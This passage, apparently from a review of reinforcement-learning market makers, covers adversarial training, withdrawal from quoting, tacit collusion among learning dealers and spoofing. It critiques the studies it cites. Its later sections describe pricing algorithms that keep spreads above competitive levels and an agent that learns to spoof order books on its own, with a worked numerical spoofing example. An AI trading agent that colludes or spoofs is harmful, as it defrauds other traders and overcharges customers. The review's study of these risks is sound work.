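The benefit also depends on what the adversary controls. When it could change only A, the standard deviation was 13.1, and when it could change only k, it was 12.7. Neither was better than training without an adversary. In both cases the adversary only kept customers away, which gave the market maker no reason to hold less inventory. Control over volatility would probably not have helped either, because an adversary that optimizes its average result gains nothing from larger price moves that are as likely to go up as down.

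Agents trained in fixed conditions did worse when the test conditions varied at random. Their profit variance rose by an average of 98%, compared with 86% for agents trained in random conditions. Spooner and Savani report that the adversarially trained agents outperformed the others in these tests too.

### Tests in more complicated markets

Yang and Xu repeated the comparison in a simulator where orders arrive in bursts and each trade pushes the price against the market maker. Their adversary chose the conditions once per session instead of at every step. They tested the agents in 19 markets and compared the average of the worst 10% of results. The original form of adversarial training beat random training in only 9 of the markets.

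The direction of the price fits the results better than the explanations they give for the failures, which are bursts of orders, strong drift combined with frequent trading, and differences in liquidity. The adversarially trained agent won in all six markets with a rising price and lost in all five with a falling price. The randomly trained agent ended its sessions owing about 1.5 units on average, compared with 0.5 for the other agent, so it gained more from falling prices. The simulator treats buying and selling alike, so this difference is probably an accident of training. The caution in the original experiment came from an adversary that could turn the price against the agent's inventory as the inventory changed, and an adversary that moves only once per session can't do that.

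Yang and Xu then added a memory network, which tracks the order of recent events, and let the adversary control the bursts and the price impact as well. This agent beat the agent from the original adversarial training in all 19 markets and the randomly trained agent in 18. But the randomly trained agent had no memory network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversary.

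In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used a milder opponent. They fitted a statistical model to market data and trained the agent on unfavourable variations of the model's predictions, but limited how far these could differ from the original. The benefit depended on the stock. On 2020 data, a version selected for profit raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.87 to 4.55 for Apple and from 1.57 to 2.41 for Tesla. For McCormick, a thinly traded stock, every learned policy lost money and the robust training made almost no difference. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) applied adversarial training to option hedging and also found gains that varied by stock.

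Chen and colleagues also simulated a market with unusually large price moves. A more cautious version of their robust agent placed its bid 0.090 from the mid-price on average, compared with 0.083 for an agent without robust training. Each agent's average was the same as in the calm market, so the robust agent's bid was already farther from the mid-price and did not move farther away when prices became more volatile. When buyers outnumbered sellers, or the reverse, the robust agent quoted slightly closer to the mid-price than the other agent.

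### An agent that can decline to quote

All these agents had to keep quoting. Exchanges usually let market makers stop quoting some of the time, and Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, tested whether a learning agent would do so. They first trained an adversary, then trained a market maker that always quoted against that adversary, and finally trained a third program to decide when to post the market maker's quotes. Because the adversary had stopped learning by then, the market maker learned a good response to one fixed opponent, which is not necessarily an equilibrium.

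The third program had two versions. One could quote on both sides or not at all, and the other could also post only a bid or only an ask. Neither could change the prices, and both took only the time and the inventory as inputs.

The agents hardly used the option to stop quoting. With the full adversary and no inventory penalty, the market maker that always quoted made 57.74 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.49. The four-action version made 57.61, with a standard deviation of 3.46, and quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time. Across all combinations of adversary and penalty, it quoted on both sides at least 96% of the time and on neither side less than 0.1% of the time. The two-action version almost never stopped quoting. Sharpe ratios improved slightly in most cases, for example from 16.54 to 16.64.

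The simulator gave the agents little reason to stop quoting. Volatility was 2 throughout, so the price typically moved by 0.14 before the agent could change its quotes, while a fill earned about 0.80. Customers arrived without knowing the next price move, so a fill never signalled that the price was about to move against the agent. The main reason to refuse a trade was to avoid unwanted inventory, and the agent already controlled its inventory through the prices it quoted.

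### When stopping beats widening

It makes more sense for a market maker to stop quoting when some customers know where the price is going. Suppose it earns a half-spread of 2 ticks on each fill, but the price sometimes moves 8 ticks against it afterwards. Its expected profit per fill is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 ticks if this happens after 10% of fills, and 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 ticks if it happens after 30%. Widening the half-spread to 3 ticks raises the expected profit in the second case to 0.6 ticks, provided that the same orders still arrive.

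Customers may leave if the market maker widens its spread. Suppose that 100 customers would trade at a half-spread of 2 ticks, and 30 of them know that the price is about to move 8 ticks. These 30 will still trade at 6 ticks, because they gain the other 2. The 70 uninformed customers gradually leave as the spread widens. The table compares a market where most of them are willing to pay more with one where they leave quickly. Profit is the half-spread times the number of customers who remain, minus the 240 ticks that the market maker loses when the price moves.

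| Half-spread | Loyal market: uninformed customers left | Loyal market: profit | Price-sensitive market: uninformed customers left | Price-sensitive market: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | −40 | 70 | −40 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 40 | −30 |
| 4 | 48 | 72 | 20 | −40 |
| 5 | 35 | 85 | 8 | −50 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 2 | −48 |

In the loyal market, the best choice is to widen to 5 ticks, and stopping would give up a profit of 85. In the price-sensitive market, every width in the table loses money, so the market maker does better by stopping. Glosten and Milgrom described this kind of shutdown.

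A cap on the spread can make a market maker stop quoting when it would otherwise have widened its spread. If a rule limits the half-spread to 2 ticks, the market maker loses 40 in either market and will stop if it can. In the loyal market, the 35 uninformed customers who would have paid 5 ticks then can't trade. A cap of 3 ticks would work better there, because the market maker would still earn 30, and 60 uninformed customers could trade.

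If the market maker has to keep quoting at 2 ticks, it needs to recover its losses at other times. When only 10% of fills lose money, it earns 120 ticks from 100 customers, enough to cover three bad periods. But competitors may push the spread below 2 ticks in calm markets, which would leave less money to cover the bad periods.

A market maker has options between widening its spread and stopping. If the danger is a sudden fall in the price, only the bid is exposed, so it can withdraw the bid and keep offering to sell. It can also quote for fewer shares. A firm that dislikes risk might still stop even when the expected profit is positive. At 3 ticks and a 30% chance of the bad move, it earns an average of 0.6 ticks per fill but loses 5 ticks when the bad move happens.

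### Training at a hundred times the volatility

*ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024), the group's second study, put something like a cap on the spread. Orders arrived in bursts, and volatility was either 2 or 200. At 200, the price, which started at 100, typically moved by 14 in a single step. Yet the agents had to use quotes that the always-quoting program had learned at a volatility of 2, and these were never more than 3 from the mid-price. If these were too narrow, an agent could only stop quoting on one side or both.

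The table shows the reported results for four-action agents trained with the full adversary and no inventory penalty.

| Volatility in training | Volatility in test | Average profit | Standard deviation | Time quoting both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.87 | 3.60 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.11 | 2.98 | 99.4% |
| 200 | 200 | 3.41 | 3.74 | 78.2% |

Wang and colleagues tried 24 combinations of adversary and penalty. In every combination, agents trained at a volatility of 2 quoted on both sides more than 91% of the time. Agents trained at 200 did so between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the combination. When they didn't, they usually dropped only one side, but one agent with a large penalty on its final inventory stopped quoting completely 45% of the time. That agent made 1.21 on average, compared with 2.31 for the corresponding always-quoting agent at a volatility of 2.

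The results Wang and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the agents trained in calm conditions adapted well to high volatility. At a volatility of 200, the value of one unit held for one step has a standard deviation of 14, but the reported standard deviation for a whole session is only about 3. The tests therefore can't have run at 200 as described. The paper is also inconsistent about the final test volatility, which one passage gives as 2 for the agents trained at 200.

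The change in quoting behaviour looks real, but it may not reflect caution. Without an inventory penalty, these agents maximise average profit, which doesn't depend on volatility in this simulator. A fill earns at most 3, while a single step can add or subtract 14 for each unit held. With this much noise, an agent could learn to drop its bid or its ask by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the mismatch between the old quotes and the new volatility, and suggest also training the quotes at a volatility of 200. That would show whether an agent that is free to widen its quotes still chooses to stop quoting.

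### Private safety and market-wide safety

Market makers are often needed most when quoting is most dangerous for them. In the price-sensitive market above, the firm saves at least 30 ticks when it stops quoting. It also makes no offer to 40 uninformed customers who would have traded at 3 ticks. Some of them may be able to wait, but an investor who has to sell today must accept whatever price is left in the book.

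The problem grows when several market makers follow similar rules. In the simulator of *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each market maker cancels its quotes when volatility passes its own threshold. The most cautious ones leave first as the price falls, and each departure thins the book and can push volatility past the next threshold. These withdrawals amplify the simulated crashes more than any other factor. The market makers in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) similarly stop trading when the price trend exceeds 24 ticks in a minute. Researchers wrote the withdrawal rule in both cases, so the simulations can show how withdrawal affects a market but not whether a learning agent would choose it. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes the same conflict in the American crash of May 2010,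 when firms considered it prudent to withdraw and prices became erratic without them.

Defenders of withdrawal can reply that a short pause could preserve more trading than it prevents, because a bankrupt market maker provides no liquidity. Suppose a firm can afford to lose 400 ticks, and a rule forces it to quote at 2 ticks through successive bad periods. If it loses 40 ticks in each, it fails after ten periods, and then its customers can't trade with it on calm days either.

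This reply is convincing when losses threaten the firm's survival. It is weaker when the agent stops quoting to avoid a small expected loss, and an agent rewarded only for its own profit will stop in both cases. Investors can also suffer if all the market makers stop quoting at once. A wide quote for a few shares would limit the firm's risk and still give a desperate seller someone to trade with.

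None of these studies of learning agents measured how withdrawal affects the market. Spooner and Savani reported that the average spread was only 0.02 wider with the full adversary than with fixed training, so making the agent safer did not make trading much more expensive. Wang and colleagues also reported how often their agents quoted. Neither measure shows what happens to other traders when the agent stops quoting. The simulators have no rival market makers, their prices are no more volatile when the agent is absent, and customers who find no quote leave without any loss. In Yang and Xu's simulator, the agent's trades move the price, but its absence does not. The zero-sum game includes only the market maker and its adversary, so it does not model investors who need to sell.

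*Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah, Wright and Wellman, 2017) offers a way to measure these effects. It compares how much traders gain in simulated markets with and without a market maker. The market maker's presence strongly tended to raise the total gains of everyone in the market. Other investors tended to benefit when the market was thin or when they were impatient, and additional market makers increased these benefits by competing on price. The market makers in the study followed hand-written strategies. Repeating the comparison with learning agents, some free to stop quoting and others obliged to continue, would show how much the rest of the market loses from each withdrawal.

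## Whether competing learners keep spreads too wide

Competition normally narrows spreads, because a dealer (a market maker that quotes directly to clients) can win its rivals' customers with a slightly better price. Dealers that learn by trial and error may never learn to undercut their rivals, or they may learn that undercutting starts a price war and so avoid it. In both cases, customers pay more than they would in a competitive market.

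### Two dealers and 100 orders

Suppose two dealers share a market of 100 orders a day. Each can quote wide and earn 2.00 dollars per order, or quote narrow and earn 1.50. Customers choose the better price, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. A dealer's daily profit is then:

| | Rival quotes wide | Rival quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer quotes wide | 100 | 0 |
| Dealer quotes narrow | 150 | 75 |

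If the dealers meet only once, each earns more by quoting narrow, whatever the other does. Both therefore quote narrow and earn 75 dollars each, which is the competitive outcome. If both quoted wide, they would earn 100 dollars each, and customers would pay 50 dollars more in total.

Repeated play can sustain the wide outcome. Suppose each dealer quotes wide until the other undercuts it, and narrow from then on. An undercutter gains 50 on the first day but loses 25 on every later day, so after three more days it is worse off. If a dealer counts each day's profit as γ times the profit of the day before, quoting wide is the better choice when:

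100/(1−γ) ≥ 150 + 75·γ/(1−γ)

This holds for any γ of at least 2/3. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message. In the strict sense, the term applies only when fear of retaliation keeps prices there. Human market makers have also been suspected of it. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, cite a 1994 study by Christie and Schultz, which found that market makers avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This made the narrowest spread a quarter instead of an eighth, and many people took it as evidence of tacit collusion.

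Learning programs can also get stuck at the wide price without any threat. Suppose two programs last quoted narrow at the same time, and each earned a profit of 75. Later both quote wide, and each earns 100. Each program now estimates 100 for wide and 75 for narrow, so it keeps quoting wide. Undercutting its rival would earn it 150, but it can learn this only by trying the narrow quote again.

A researcher can tell these two cases apart by forcing one program to undercut and watching the other. If the rival cuts its own price for a while and both then return to the wide quote, retaliation may be holding the price up. If the rival doesn't react and the undercutter earns more, the programs had explored too little. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of agents that execute large orders, argues that researchers need to find this kind of retaliation before calling high profits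 collusive. Many studies look only at prices. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), which examines overpricing between a learning market maker and a learning customer, notes that the literature often connects collusion with overpricing because collusion causes overpricing. But overpricing has other causes too.

### Wide spreads in a competitive market

A spread can also widen because the risk has grown. In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) study dealers facing a customer who knows an asset's value and always trades, buying if the value is above the mid-price and selling if it is below. As in Glosten and Milgrom's model, competing dealers make no profit on average, and their spread grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the asset's value if the distribution of values keeps its shape.

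Onger and Foscari warn that investigators could mistake such widening for collusion. To detect overpricing, investigators would have to compare the spread with the competitive spread at the same volatility, which is hard to calculate outside a simulation.

### Dealers who learn side by side

In an early study, Ganesh and colleagues (2019) placed a reinforcement-learning market maker in a simulated dealer market. The agent learned about its competitor's pricing and skewed its quotes to manage inventory. Because the researchers focused on one learning agent, the study doesn't show what happens when every dealer learns.

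Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, simulate a market in which all the dealers learn. A client who wants to trade asks every dealer for a quote, and the market price follows a random walk with no trend. The model is a stochastic differential game with partial information, which means that prices and client requests are random, time is continuous, and each dealer knows its own inventory, quotes and profits but not its rivals'.

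Cont and Xiong calculated two benchmarks. The competitive one is a Nash equilibrium between the dealers, which they found by letting each dealer repeatedly choose the best reply to the others' latest quotes until the quotes settled. The collusive one is the set of quotes chosen by a cartel that sees every dealer's inventory and maximises total profit after a charge for inventory. They proved that this is a Pareto optimum, meaning that no other set of quotes would make one dealer better off without making another worse off. An exact calculation would have been too slow, so they approximated the cartel's quotes with a linear function of the inventories.

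Cont and Xiong then trained two dealers with separate actor-critic networks that exchanged no information. Each network started from the quotes of a dealer with no competitors. Training lasted 500 rounds of 500 requests, and they repeated the whole process 100 times. Each dealer could hold or owe at most 5 units, and the charge for an inventory of q units was 0.005·q² per unit of time.

Both programs learned to skew their quotes to reduce inventory. On average, their quotes were wider than the competitive benchmark at every inventory level and wider than the cartel's at most levels. Cont and Xiong then tested the trained policies over 1,000 requests from each of the 121 possible combinations of starting inventories, and the spreads stayed above the competitive level. Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion, but they define the term by prices alone.

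### A benchmark for a different market

The programs quoted wider spreads than a cartel would, which is strange because a cartel already quotes as wide as is profitable, so going wider should lose money. This probably happened because the benchmarks and the training used different rules for filling orders.

In the benchmarks, clients can refuse to trade. Under the formula Cont and Xiong use, about 17% of requests lead to a trade if both dealers quote 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) from the market price, and only 3% if both quote 2. In the training simulation, every request leads to a trade and the formula determines only which dealer gets it, so the dealers lose no business if both quote twice as far from the market price.

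A simplified calculation that ignores inventory costs shows how much this matters. The table gives each quote's distance from the market price, in basis points.

| | Clients can refuse | Every request trades |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing dealers | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| A cartel | 0.76 | 5, the limit of the programs' quotes |

Under the rule used in training, ordinary competition produces wider quotes than a cartel would choose under the benchmark rule. The programs could therefore have quoted wider than both benchmarks while competing normally. The experiment shows that they didn't reach the calculated competitive quotes, but it doesn't show that they colluded. Recalculating the benchmarks with every request filled would make the comparison fair.

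Retaliation is also hard to see in this design, because a finished policy sets its quotes from its own inventory alone and can't detect that a rival has undercut it. One program could still influence the other while both were learning. A test that forced one to undercut the other during training might show whether this influence kept spreads wide.

The number of dealers affects the competitive benchmark. At the same inventory, five dealers quote closer to the market price than two do, but increasing the number to ten doesn't lower quotes further at about half of the inventory levels. *Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets* (Xiong, 2024) extends the work to a very large population of dealers. Identical dealers again learned quotes above the competitive level, but differences between dealers reduced the effect. This matters because real trading firms differ in their software,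 costs and limits.

Cont and Xiong's model can't show how volatility affects overpricing, because its dealers maximise average profit minus a fixed charge for inventory, and neither depends on volatility.

### Wide spreads without retaliation

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) found wide spreads even though its design ruled out retaliation. Its dealers use a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of earlier prices or trades, so neither can base its quote on what the other did before.

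In the main experiment, a client wants to buy one share, which is worth either 0 or 4 dollars with equal probability. The client's valuation is the true worth plus a random personal component with a standard deviation of 5. The client buys if the lower of two offers is below this valuation, which happens more often when the share is worth 4. The dealers therefore face adverse selection, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. They would break even at 2.68. Because prices move in steps of 0.10, the highest price that competing dealers could sustain in equilibrium is 2.80.

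Each program keeps a profit estimate for each of 139 prices. After quoting a price to a client, it moves that price's estimate 1% of the way towards the profit it received. It usually quotes the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. The chance of a random pick after t clients is exp(−0.00008·t), so random picks become rare.

Colliard and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times, with a million clients each time. In every run, both programs ended up rating the same price highest, and that price was above the break-even price. It averaged 4.97, a half-spread of 2.97 over the share's average worth of 2.00. The half-spread in the least competitive equilibrium is 0.80.

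A program could have earned more by undercutting its rival. If both quote 5.00, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. If one lowers its price to 4.90, its average rises to 0.59 because it no longer has to share the buyers. But its profit from any one client varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. It earns nothing if the client doesn't buy, 0.90 if the client buys a share worth 4, and 4.90 if the client buys a share that turns out to be worthless.

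With that much noise, a program would need roughly 110 tries at each of the two prices for the difference to reach two standard errors. It tries each price at random only about 90 times in the whole run, and half of those tries come in the first 8,700 clients, when the rival's price is still changing. Prices fell during the first 20,000 clients and then settled. At high prices, the gain from undercutting is large compared with the noise. As prices fall, the gain shrinks while the random tries become rarer.

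Learning is harder when the rival is also learning, because the profit from any price depends on the rival's price at the time. To test this, Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5.00. The other dealer learned to undercut it, and its average preferred price reached 4.90 after about 46,000 clients. When both dealers were learning, they did not learn to undercut each other in this way, even with a million clients.

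### Volatility, more dealers and smaller price steps

When Colliard and colleagues made the share more volatile by widening the gap between its two possible values, the programs' spreads widened and their average profit per trade rose. In a competitive market, the spread would also widen, but only enough to cover the larger losses to informed clients. The programs earned more than that because the wider gap made their results noisier, so they stopped undercutting each other at a higher price.

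Informed clients, by contrast, lowered the dealers' profit per trade. In a second version of the market, clients bought just as often, but their decisions were unrelated to the share's value. Spreads were narrower because the dealers had no adverse selection to cover, yet the dealers earned more per trade. The standard deviation of the undercutter's profit was 1.7 in this version, compared with 1.3 in the first. The effect of a turbulent period on dealers' profits therefore depends partly on whether it brings more informed trading or only larger price moves.

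The programs also reacted faster to bad news than to good. After training, Colliard and colleagues raised the gap between the two values from 4 to 7 for 1,000 clients. The half-spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients and came down gradually afterwards. When the researchers lowered the gap to 1 instead, the programs didn't change their prices. Smaller losses made the current price look better, and the programs no longer experimented enough to find that a lower price would earn more. If trained market makers behave this way, spreads could widen quickly at the start of a crisis but fail to narrow when conditions become calmer than those in training.

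Rare situations may be especially expensive for customers. In an extended version of the experiment, two clients arrived one after the other before the dealers learned what the share was worth. In Glosten and Milgrom's theory, competing dealers raise their price from 2.80 to 3.40 after the first client buys. The programs raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80. Each situation that follows a purchase came up less often than the opening one, so the programs had fewer chances to learn to undercut each other there. This result is worrying because market crises are also rare, although the experiment included nothing like a crash.

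Spreads narrowed gradually as the number of dealer programs rose from two to ten, whereas standard theory predicts that two are enough for full competition. With more dealers, each receives a smaller share when prices are equal, so it is easier to learn that undercutting is profitable. At a price of 5.00, two dealers earn 0.30 each and five earn 0.12 each, but a lone undercutter earns 0.59 in both cases.

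The effect of smaller price steps depended on how much the programs could experiment. When Colliard and colleagues reduced the step from 1.00 to 0.10, spreads widened, because the programs had to divide the same number of experiments among more prices. When the researchers allowed more experiments, so that each price received as many as before, smaller steps narrowed the spreads. Cartea, Chang and Penalva similarly found that large steps obstruct competition, while small ones reduce customers' costs but slow learning.

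More exploration would make the market more competitive, but firms have little reason to make their programs explore more. Colliard and colleagues let one dealer try other learning speeds and exploration schedules, and even after 1,000 trial runs, no alternative clearly raised profit. A program that explores more undercuts its rival for a while, but the rival eventually lowers its price too and both earn less. Colliard and colleagues found that a rational human dealer has no incentive to keep undercutting a program, for the same reason.

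These results come from a very simple market. The dealers hold no inventory, sell one share at a time, and learn its true value after each client or pair of clients. More advanced algorithms might need fewer experiments, for example by using what they learn at one price to estimate profits at nearby prices.

### "Competition without Collusion"

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, reached a more reassuring conclusion, which they put in their subtitle: "Competition without Collusion". They trained four market makers with PPO:

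- Agent A learned alone, in a market whose volatility and order flow an adversary controlled.
- B1 learned to maximise its own profit while trading against a finished version of A.
- B2 learned to make A's reward as low as possible.
- B\* learned to combine both aims and could choose how much weight to give each. In the tests it gave about 70% to its own profit.

They then tested the finished agents in a market with fixed volatility and order flow. The table shows the average distance of each agent's quotes from the mid-price, its share of all orders and its average profit.

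| Agents in the market | Quote distance | Share of orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.48 | 99.7% | 506 |
| B1 alone | 2.10 | 99.5% | 437 |
| A / B1 | 2.49 / 2.13 | 37% / 63% | 193 / 275 |
| A / B2 | 2.52 / 1.48 | 16% / 84% | 81 / 261 |
| A / B\* | 2.53 / 2.10 | 33% / 67% | 172 / 285 |
| B1 / copy of B1 | 2.12 / 2.12 | 50% / 50% | 219 / 223 |
| B1 / B2 | 2.17 / 1.48 | 24% / 76% | 105 / 234 |
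| B1 / B\* | 2.15 / 2.13 | 47% / 53% | 215 / 219 |

B2 improved prices for customers. The average order traded 2.48 from the mid-price when A was alone and about 1.65 from it after B2 joined, because most orders went to B2. Adding B1 instead reduced the average only to about 2.26.

Wang and colleagues looked for collusion by measuring how similarly the agents behaved. The bids of A and B1 were never nearly equal, their asks differed by 0.56 on average, and both agents had fills on the same side of the market in only 21% of steps. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of collusion.

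Similar quotes are a poor test of overpricing, however. In the two-dealer example, the quotes are identical when both dealers quote wide spreads and also when both quote narrow ones. Different quotes don't rule out overpricing either, because both spreads can be too wide by different amounts. B1 and its copy had nearly equal bids 47% of the time, as one would expect from two agents with the same policy.

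The training also left little room for retaliation. A had finished training before the B agents learned, so it couldn't change its policy in response to them, and no agent could see its rival's quotes. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents that learn together and observe each other's prices would collude. Wang and colleagues suggest that collusion didn't appear because the agents couldn't influence the mid-price. But dealers can overcharge customers by widening the spread around any mid-price, and Cont and Xiong's dealers couldn't influence the mid-price either.

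### Orders that arrive at any price

In Wang and colleagues' simulator, wide quotes don't drive customers away. The simulator gives each agent a weight of exp(−α·d), where d is the distance of its quote from the mid-price, and divides all arriving orders in proportion to these weights. A lone agent therefore receives every order, up to a limit on its trades, however wide its quotes are. This is why A could quote a spread of almost 5 and still fill 99.7% of orders.

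Under this rule, a lone market maker would do best to quote as wide as the simulator allowed. The results for A and B1 trading alone are therefore not a monopoly benchmark, and comparing a pair of agents with them can't show how competitive the pair is. The study doesn't calculate a competitive benchmark either.

The reported market shares fit an α of about 1.5. If inventory costs are small, a rough estimate is that two agents that each maximise their own profit would settle at 2/α, or about 1.33, from the mid-price. B1 and its copy quoted 2.12, about 60% wider.

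The profits in the table support the same conclusion. Against B1, a copy of B1 earned about 220, while B2 quoted much closer to the mid-price and earned 234. The difference is small compared with the variation in the results, but it suggests that either of two B1 agents could have earned more by quoting a narrower spread. Their spreads were probably wider than the competitive level, which would mean that they had failed to learn the best reply and would not be evidence of collusion.

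Wang and colleagues also report that A earned more when the adversary controlled the market (626) than when the market was fixed (506), and take this as evidence that its strategy generalises well. The order arrival rate was 400 in the fixed market, but the adversary could move it between 300 and 500. A's quotes and its share of orders hardly changed, so an arrival rate close to 500 would explain nearly all of the 24% increase in earnings. The number of steps without a fill for A also fell from 27 to 17, which fits a similar increase in orders if a session has 200 steps.

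B1's profit rose by 23% even though it had never trained with the adversary. The adversary had learned to lower the reward of a fixed quoting rule, and that reward included a penalty for inventory. More orders can lower the reward by increasing inventory, but they also bring more income to any agent that receives every order at a wide spread. The higher profit therefore shows that the "adverse" market was better for these agents, not that adversarial training had made A robust.

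### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in ways that affect both the learned spreads and what one can conclude from them.

| | What a narrower quote wins | Can customers leave? | Rival during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliard and colleagues | every order | yes | learning |
| Cont and Xiong | a larger share | only in the benchmarks | learning |
| Wang and colleagues | a larger share | no | finished (A had none) |
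| Onger and Foscari | every order on that side | no | learning |

How much a dealer gains by undercutting depends on how orders are shared. In Colliard and colleagues' market, a dealer that undercuts a shared price by one step goes from serving half the buyers to serving all of them. In Wang and colleagues' market, with α at 1.5, an agent that moves its quotes 0.1 closer to the mid-price raises its share of orders from 50% to 54%. Even perfect competitors would keep a positive profit under the second rule, so a wide spread there is weaker evidence of a problem. Both situations occur in real markets. On an exchange, an order at the best price trades first, while clients who request quotes from dealers may also care about speed or an existing relationship.

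In Onger and Foscari's simulator, customers trade however much they are charged, so the dealers as a group lose no business by raising prices. Competition can still keep prices down, and in equilibrium the dealers earn nothing because a rival would undercut any price that made a profit. But if the dealers fail to undercut each other, only the simulator's limit on quotes stops them from charging more.

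The choice of algorithm determines whether the dealers learn that undercutting is profitable. Onger and Foscari study "no-internal-regret" learners. Suppose both dealers in the earlier example quote wide for 100 days. Each earns 10,000 dollars, but could have earned 15,000 by replacing every wide quote with a narrow one while its rival's quotes stayed the same. The 5,000-dollar difference is the dealer's regret. A no-internal-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so two such learners can't stay at the wide price forever. Onger and Foscari prove that the learners' average play approaches the competitive quotes as the price step shrinks, if the distribution of asset values meets an extra condition.

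The Q-learning programs of Colliard and colleagues have no such guarantee, because they almost stop experimenting. When the researchers kept the programs experimenting above a minimum rate, prices became much more competitive. Two markets with the same customers and number of dealers can therefore have very different spreads, depending on how the programs experiment.

An agent learns more easily against a rival whose strategy doesn't change, as the experiment with a fixed price of 5.00 showed, but it doesn't learn how a rival might respond. In the two-dealer example, an agent trained against a rival that always quotes wide learns that undercutting earns 150 a day. If the real rival is learning too, it will eventually respond, and the profit will fall to 75 a day. A firm that retrains its agent on this experience might then teach it to quote wide again.

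## Deceiving learned policies and learning to deceive

A learned policy sets its quotes from what it observes, so a trader who can change what it observes can change its quotes. Spoofers do this by placing orders they intend to cancel. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain that market participants interpret one-sided pressure in the order book as a real shift in the number of people who want to buy or sell. A separate danger is that an agent rewarded only for profit may discover by itself that spoofing is profitable.

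### A false balance of orders

Suppose a market maker bids 100.00 and asks 100.50, with 100 shares on each side of the book. It has learned that prices tend to rise when buy orders outnumber sell orders, so it moves both quotes up by 0.40 when the buy side holds more than twice as many shares as the sell side, and down by 0.40 in the opposite case.

A manipulator places a false buy order for 150 shares at 100.00. The market maker raises its bid to 100.40, and the manipulator sells 10 shares to the market maker at that price and cancels the false order. The manipulator then places a false sell order for 150 shares, the market maker lowers its ask to 100.10, and the manipulator buys the 10 shares back. The manipulator has made 3.00 dollars at the market maker's expense, although nothing about the share has changed. The false buy order was fairly safe, because anyone selling in the meantime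 would have traded with the market maker's higher bid first.

The manipulator's gain per share is twice the shift in the quotes minus the spread, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A market maker can make this round trip unprofitable by keeping the shift below half its spread. Even a shift that small gives a better price to someone who wanted to sell anyway.

Training on recorded data doesn't prepare an agent for traders who try to deceive it. Most of the recorded orders were probably genuine, and none were meant to fool the agent, because it didn't exist yet. Once it trades live, other traders can study how its quotes respond to orders.

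### What the victims lose

Nobody appears to have measured how much a learned market maker loses to false orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) provides the closest evidence. It simulated a market with 1,000 ordinary traders and 10 fast ones that follow the imbalance in the order book. Byrd then added either an honest trading program or one that bought shares, posted false buy orders and sold once the price had risen.

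Nine of the imbalance traders lost an average of 1,654 dollars a day each with the honest program and 158,853 with the spoofer. The tenth, which had the fastest connection to the exchange, gained 1,985 with the honest program and lost 14,827 with the spoofer.

The spoofer made $48,627 a day. Byrd's averages imply that the ten imbalance traders together lost about $1.44 million, so about 97% of the money went to ordinary traders on the other side of their mistaken trades. A victim's losses can therefore be far larger than the manipulator's profit. The amounts are partly artificial, though, because the victims followed a fixed rule and kept trading however much they lost, whereas a real firm would soon have switched the program off.

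The experiment suggests that traders lose less if they are fast, and less still if they ignore the order book, as the ordinary traders did. Speed probably helps because a fast trader can act on a false signal before others do and get out sooner. Ignoring the order book is expensive for a market maker, though, since Cheridito and Weiss's agent probably owed most of its advantage over fixed rules to the order-book imbalance.

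A market maker could instead leave out suspicious orders when it calculates the imbalance. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) estimates how a new order's size and distance from the best price change the likely next price move. It then compares a manipulator's expected cost with and without the order to derive a rule for flagging orders that would be worth faking. The check takes less than 100 microseconds per order. However, a genuine large order can look exactly like a fake one, and a market maker that ignores it loses information.

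Recent trades are harder to fake than orders waiting in the book, because each trade costs money, so a policy that relies more on trades should be harder to mislead. Designers could also put spoofers into the training simulator. The adversaries in the earlier experiments changed the price trend and the flow of customers but couldn't post false orders, so the market makers trained against them never had to learn how far to trust the book. Spoofers can adapt too. Byrd describes work by Wang and Wellman in which one program learned to disguise spoofing as market making while another learned to detect it.

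### Spoofing without a spoofing instruction

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, studied when a market maker's own algorithm would learn to spoof. At each step, their market maker can post a small order at the best bid or ask, post a large one, trade immediately or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before the next step. No single action is manipulative, but the market maker can spoof by placing a large order on one side and then an order on the other.

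The algorithm observes its inventory and the imbalance between the volumes at the two best prices:

ω = (bid volume − ask volume) / (bid volume + ask volume)

The book counts as buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3, meaning the bid volume is more than twice the ask volume, and as sell-heavy when ω is below −1/3. The reward is the change in wealth minus the inventory penalty α·q².

Spoofing is attractive because other traders respond to the imbalance it creates. Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to estimate how often an order for one share, placed at the back of the queue, would fill within five seconds. The results for Cisco were as follows.

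| State of the book | Sell order fills | Buy order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 6.7% | 18.5% |
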